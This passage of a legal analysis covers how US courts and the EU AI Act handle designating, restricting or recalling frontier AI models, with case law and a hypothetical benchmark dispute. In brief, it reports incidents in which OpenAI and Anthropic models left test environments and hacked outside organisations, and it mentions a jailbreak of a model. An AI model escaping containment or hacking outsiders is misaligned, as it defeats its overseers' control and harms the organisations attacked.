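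Even a company that wins may get little practical relief. The D.C. Circuit didn't decide whether the evidence against Hesai was sufficient, and it left the designation in place while the Pentagon corrected the procedure. The court cited the national security concerns in earlier cases and noted that the Pentagon had listed Hesai again in June. If a court treated a model restriction the same way, the developer would get to see the unclassified evidence and reply, but the model would stay off the market in the meantime. Lin gave Anthropic more relief because she had found the designation itself unlawful, not just the procedure.

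### Unequal treatment of similar companies

DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which DJI said belonged to the same Chinese programme. Judge Garcia rejected the argument because the record contained no evidence about those companies and the Pentagon had never considered them. An agency acts unreasonably when it departs from positions it has already taken in similar situations. In an earlier case, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Securities and Exchange Commission for approving two bitcoin products and rejecting a third that seemed much the same. But an agency needn't investigate every similar company before acting against one.

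Under this rule, an agency that tests five AI models and restricts one has to explain why the other four are different. An agency that tests only the model it restricts can say that it has taken no position on the rest, so it has less to explain in court even though it has weaker evidence of how that model compares with others.

A developer could argue that the DJI ruling shouldn't apply. The court was worried about making the Pentagon search the world for similar companies, but only a handful of developers make frontier models, and CAISI has already tested several of them. An official may also have unintentionally committed the government to a position by saying in June that other companies' models were not above the Mythos bar. Under ordinary review, the government might have to show the basis for that claim. Congress could remove the problem by requiring the agency to run the same tests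 on every model near the threshold.

Courts defer more to the government when Congress singles out the company. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok argued that other companies collect similar data, but the Court held that TikTok's size and a foreign adversary's potential control over it justified different treatment, and that the government needn't solve every part of a problem at once. The Court also accepted Congress's prediction that China might exploit the data, without requiring proof that China had done so.

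The TikTok ruling would give the government some help in defending a law against one model, but the Supreme Court stressed that its decision was narrow. A capability lead is also harder to establish than TikTok's Chinese ownership and roughly 170 million American users. The lead may disappear within months, so the law could remain in force after the reason for treating one model differently had gone.

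### A statute that names one model

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. The ban applies to legislatures, so it would not cover an agency's letter to one developer. A law naming Fable 5 would single out its maker, so a court would have to decide whether the law was a punishment.

The D.C. Circuit faced this question in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), after Congress barred federal agencies from using the Russian company's security software. The court looked at three things:

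- whether the burden resembles historical punishments, such as banishment or exclusion from a profession
- whether the law reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, given how heavy the burden is
- whether the legislative record shows that Congress meant to punish

The court ruled against Kaspersky because its software had deep access to the computers it protected, Russian intelligence might exploit that access, and the company could still sell to everyone except the federal government. Kaspersky objected that other companies' software posed similar risks. The court replied that Congress could deal with Kaspersky first because it had good evidence that the company was the most urgent threat.

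A law that kept federal agencies from buying one AI model would probably survive for the same reasons. A ban on all sales would be much more burdensome, so Congress would need better evidence that the model was dangerous and that a milder rule wouldn't be enough. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless rejected a bill of attainder claim in the TikTok case before it reached the Supreme Court. TikTok's owner could avoid that ban by selling the app. Congress could similarly agree to lift a ban on an AI model once its safeguards passed a specified test, which would make the law look more like prevention than punishment.

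## How does the European Union designate a model, and how could that be challenged?

The EU's AI Act separates designating a model from restricting it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can designate a model by placing it in a legal category that adds safety duties but leaves the model on sale. It needs a different power to limit sales or have the model recalled. Benchmarks can conflict in either case, but a provider (the company that develops the model) would probably find a designation much harder to overturn than a recall.

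### Which models count

The legal category is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and systemic risk roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable of these models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks, biological and nuclear incidents, and loss of control over AI among its examples.

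The European Commission's *Article 51* lists two ways a model can enter the category. The model may have "high impact capabilities", which the Commission evaluates with technical tools, including benchmarks. Or the Commission may decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is comparative but looser than a ranking, because a model in fifth place can qualify if it is close enough to the first. It doesn't specify how close the model must be, or whether it must match the most advanced models on every capability.

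### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A common estimate of the number of operations is

6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold. With twice as many tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over.

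A developer can make this calculation before training starts. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. But the number measures the computation used to train a model, not the model's capabilities. The leading models almost certainly exceed the threshold, so it can't distinguish between them, and an efficiently trained model could match them while staying below it.

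A provider above the threshold can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the provider has to show this from the model's capabilities, so it can use benchmarks as a defence. Because the burden of proof is on the provider, the Commission can reject the argument if the tests are inconclusive, and the model then remains classified as posing systemic risk.

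### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that took less computation to train. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of computation
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
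- the model's reach among businesses, with a presumption of high market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

The Commission can start this process itself or respond to an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the category. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to give the facts and its reasons. A simple majority is enough to send an alert, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. A panel that split 31 to 29 over conflicting tests could therefore still send one, and the Commission would then have to decide for itself.

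The Act doesn't say what to do when benchmarks conflict, and it doesn't name or weight any benchmarks. Its closest guidance is in *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage which says that benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. The European Commission could therefore discount a test whose answers had leaked, or designate a model with mixed results. Its guidance on AI agents says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", so one strong result on long hacking tasks might outweigh several mediocre ones on exam questions.

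The Commission could make designation more predictable by adding benchmarks through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states can veto. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change Articles 51 and 52 (EUR-Lex).

### Turning many tests into one measure

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published outside proposals for measuring capability under the Act. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining a diverse set of benchmarks by principal components analysis. This method puts each benchmark's scores on a common scale and then looks for the weighted sum

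*C* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

that varies most between models, where *z* is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark and *w* is that benchmark's weight. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or the sum could grow without limit.) Benchmarks that rise and fall together get the largest weights, since they seem to reflect a shared ability.

That suits a law about general capability, and officials don't have to choose the weights by hand. But the weights don't reflect how dangerous each ability is. Suppose two general knowledge tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and each has a correlation of only 0.2 with a hacking test. The hacking test then gets about 45% of the weight of either knowledge test, although a regulator worried about cyberattacks would want it to count for more.

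*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that uses safety benchmarks as well as capability. Only models above a capability threshold, or meant for high-risk uses, would face the more expensive safety tests. This is a better use of a general index, because a high score would lead to closer testing instead of deciding the designation by itself. The Joint Research Centre says the study does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

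### What designation changes

Designation places extra duties on a model's provider rather than banning the model. According to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. Most leading developers already do some version of all this. A mistaken designation therefore does much less harm than a mistaken ban, so officials can reasonably designate a model on weaker evidence than a ban would require.

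A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category. By early December 2026 there was no clear public record of such a list, or of any model being designated.

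### Taking a model off the market

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts the Commission's powers to demand documents, test models and impose fines among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

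The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The text doesn't attach that condition to a recall, although a recall is much harsher, and it doesn't require the Commission to designate the model first. A court would probably insist on evidence at least as strong for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

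Officials can begin with a structured dialogue. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the provider's promises binding and close the matter. In a case like Amazon's jailbreak, the Commission could have made Anthropic's promise of a new classifier legally binding without taking Fable 5 off sale.

Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can also run its own tests or appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers ask for the model's weights and for all the access that the provider's employees have, so they could test a model with and without its safeguards. They can also make the provider turn off logging so that the provider doesn't learn which tasks they use.

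The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market in an emergency, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach of the Act. A missing risk assessment could be such a breach, but a high score on a hacking test could not.

A provider could challenge this emergency power itself. The Act's enforcement rules for general-purpose models don't mention interim measures, so the Commission may have given itself a power that legislators withheld. In its defence, the Commission could cite *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court of Justice found an unwritten power to take interim measures in competition law. But the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act both expressly provide for interim measures, which suggests that legislators now write this power into the law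 when they want it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers under the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It calls technical dialogue with providers "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Later in August, it made its first regulatory move under the Act by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

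In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had left test environments and hacked outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said on the record only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

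Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. Either way, these cases are about how companies contained their models, so they won't settle how the Commission should compare capabilities.

### What EU judges would check

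Except in urgent cases, the Act gives a provider at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure against it. The provider then normally has two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the decision. A provider should also be able to challenge a "request" under Article 93, because ignoring one can lead to a fine.

The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, which rarely happens. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, asked for a suspension after the Commission designated it under the Digital Markets Act, and the court's president refused in February 2024.

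The leading statement on technical evidence comes from *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). The Commission had blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, which dominated carton packaging, and Sidel, which made machines for plastic bottles. It predicted that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to take over the market for bottling equipment. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission and held that judges must check whether evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it supports the conclusion.

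"Consistent" can't mean that every benchmark must agree, or the Commission could hardly ever act on benchmark results. The completeness requirement is a bigger risk for the Commission because, like a US agency, it could lose in court if it cites only the tests that support its decision.

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is more helpful to regulators. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth, because it might make bacteria resistant to human medicines. The General Court upheld the ban under the precautionary principle, even though the EU's scientific committee had advised that the evidence didn't show an immediate risk.

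But the court also held that a "purely hypothetical" risk isn't enough, and that the authorities must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. If they depart from their expert committee's opinion, they have to give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. So if the AI Act's scientific panel concluded that a model was no more dangerous than its rivals, the Commission could still restrict it, but would have to answer the panel's reasoning in detail. The precautionary principle developed in environmental and health law. EU courts would probably extend it to AI-assisted cyberattacks, but they haven't yet had to decide.

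Proportionality requires that a measure can achieve its aim, that no milder measure would work as well, and that its burden isn't excessive. Designation should easily pass this test. A recall is harder to defend if a new classifier would block the jailbreak, or if attackers could get the same help from a model that stays on sale.

The principle of equal treatment requires an objective reason for treating comparable models differently. This would matter most if the Commission recalled only one of two models with similar scores and safeguards. But EU courts don't excuse a company for breaking the law just because another company broke it and went unpunished. If both providers had skipped their risk assessments, the first one caught couldn't use the other's violation as a defence.

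### How numerical thresholds have fared

Companies have already challenged similar thresholds in other EU digital laws, mostly without success. The Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The Act presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it meets several size thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company can rebut this presumption under a provision worded almost the same as the one in the AI Act.

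In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), ByteDance argued that most of its market value came from China and that TikTok was a challenger to established platforms. The General Court found some errors in the Commission's reasoning but upheld the designation because the errors didn't affect the result. TikTok had grown quickly, and its young users spent more time on it than on rival networks. ByteDance then appealed.

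Companies can succeed with a rebuttal before a case reaches court. In 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not gateways of this kind, even though they met the thresholds. AI providers may have a slightly better chance than ByteDance had, because the Digital Markets Act lets the Commission reject arguments that don't "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the AI Act omits that word.

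The Digital Services Act gives platforms fewer grounds to contest their designation. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU counts as "very large", even if it argues that it poses little risk. In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the fashion retailer argued that only about 31 million of its 83 million users had seen products from outside sellers, the part of its business that the law covered. It couldn't show which users those were, so the General Court let the Commission count all 83 million. An AI provider with poor records of its training runs or tests could have the same problem.

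Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing among other things that online shops don't pose systemic risks. The General Court rejected this argument in *Amazon EU v Commission* (2025), because legislators have wide discretion and could reasonably think that very large marketplaces do. The court would probably give the same answer to a provider that called 10²⁵ operations an arbitrary number.

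Meta and TikTok won a case in 2025 over the fees that pay for supervision under the Digital Services Act. The General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set its method of counting users in those decisions rather than in a delegated act, as the law required. An AI provider could make a similar argument if the Commission adopted a fixed formula for combining benchmarks without a delegated act. The argument would be weaker if the formula were only one part of an overall assessment.

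### A model that comes first twice and fifth three times

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, too few for the presumption to apply. The Commission compares it with other leading models on five hypothetical tests of 200 tasks each, then designates it.

| Test | Designated model | Leading rival | Designated model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 62% | 55% | 1st |
| Long unsupervised tasks | 58% | 54% | 1st |
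| Science | 91% | 93% | 5th |
| Mathematics | 88% | 90% | 5th |
| Languages | 60% | 78% | 5th |

The ranks make the disagreement look larger than it is. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points on each of the first two tests and 3 points on science and mathematics, so all four gaps could be due to chance. Only the gap in languages is clear, at 18 points, or four standard errors.

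The company points out that its model came fifth on most of the tests and averages 71.8%, against the rival's 74.0%. The Commission replies that hacking and long unsupervised tasks are more relevant to systemic risk. If each of those counts for 30% and the other three tests share the remaining 40% equally, the company's model leads by 67.9% to 67.5%. The Act doesn't prescribe either these weights or the equal weights behind the company's averages.

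Because no presumption applies, the Commission has to show that the model's capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It doesn't have to show that the model is the best at hacking, and near-ties on four tests out of five are decent evidence of equivalence. If the company had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model, the presumption would have applied, and the company would have had to use the same scores to prove that the model wasn't equivalent. It would probably have failed.

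The company's best argument is that the Act is concerned with general-purpose models, and a model this weak at languages may be a specialized one instead. But if that argument succeeded, a model that was excellent at cyberattacks could avoid the rules by being poor at translation. That would be hard to reconcile with a law that lists cyberattacks among its systemic risks.

 The Commission would probably win if its decision reported all five results and explained why two of them mattered most.

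An equal treatment claim would be weak if it relied on a comparison with rivals above the threshold, since they already have the same duties. It would be stronger if another model below the threshold had similar scores and the Commission had not designated it.

A recall based on the same five scores would be much harder to defend, because the scores don't measure the model's safeguards and a rival model with nearly the same hacking score would stay on sale.

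After six months, the company could ask for a reassessment and point to newer models. If the most advanced models by then scored 85% on hacking tests, a model that scored 62% would no longer match them, although it could still do as much damage as when the Commission designated it.
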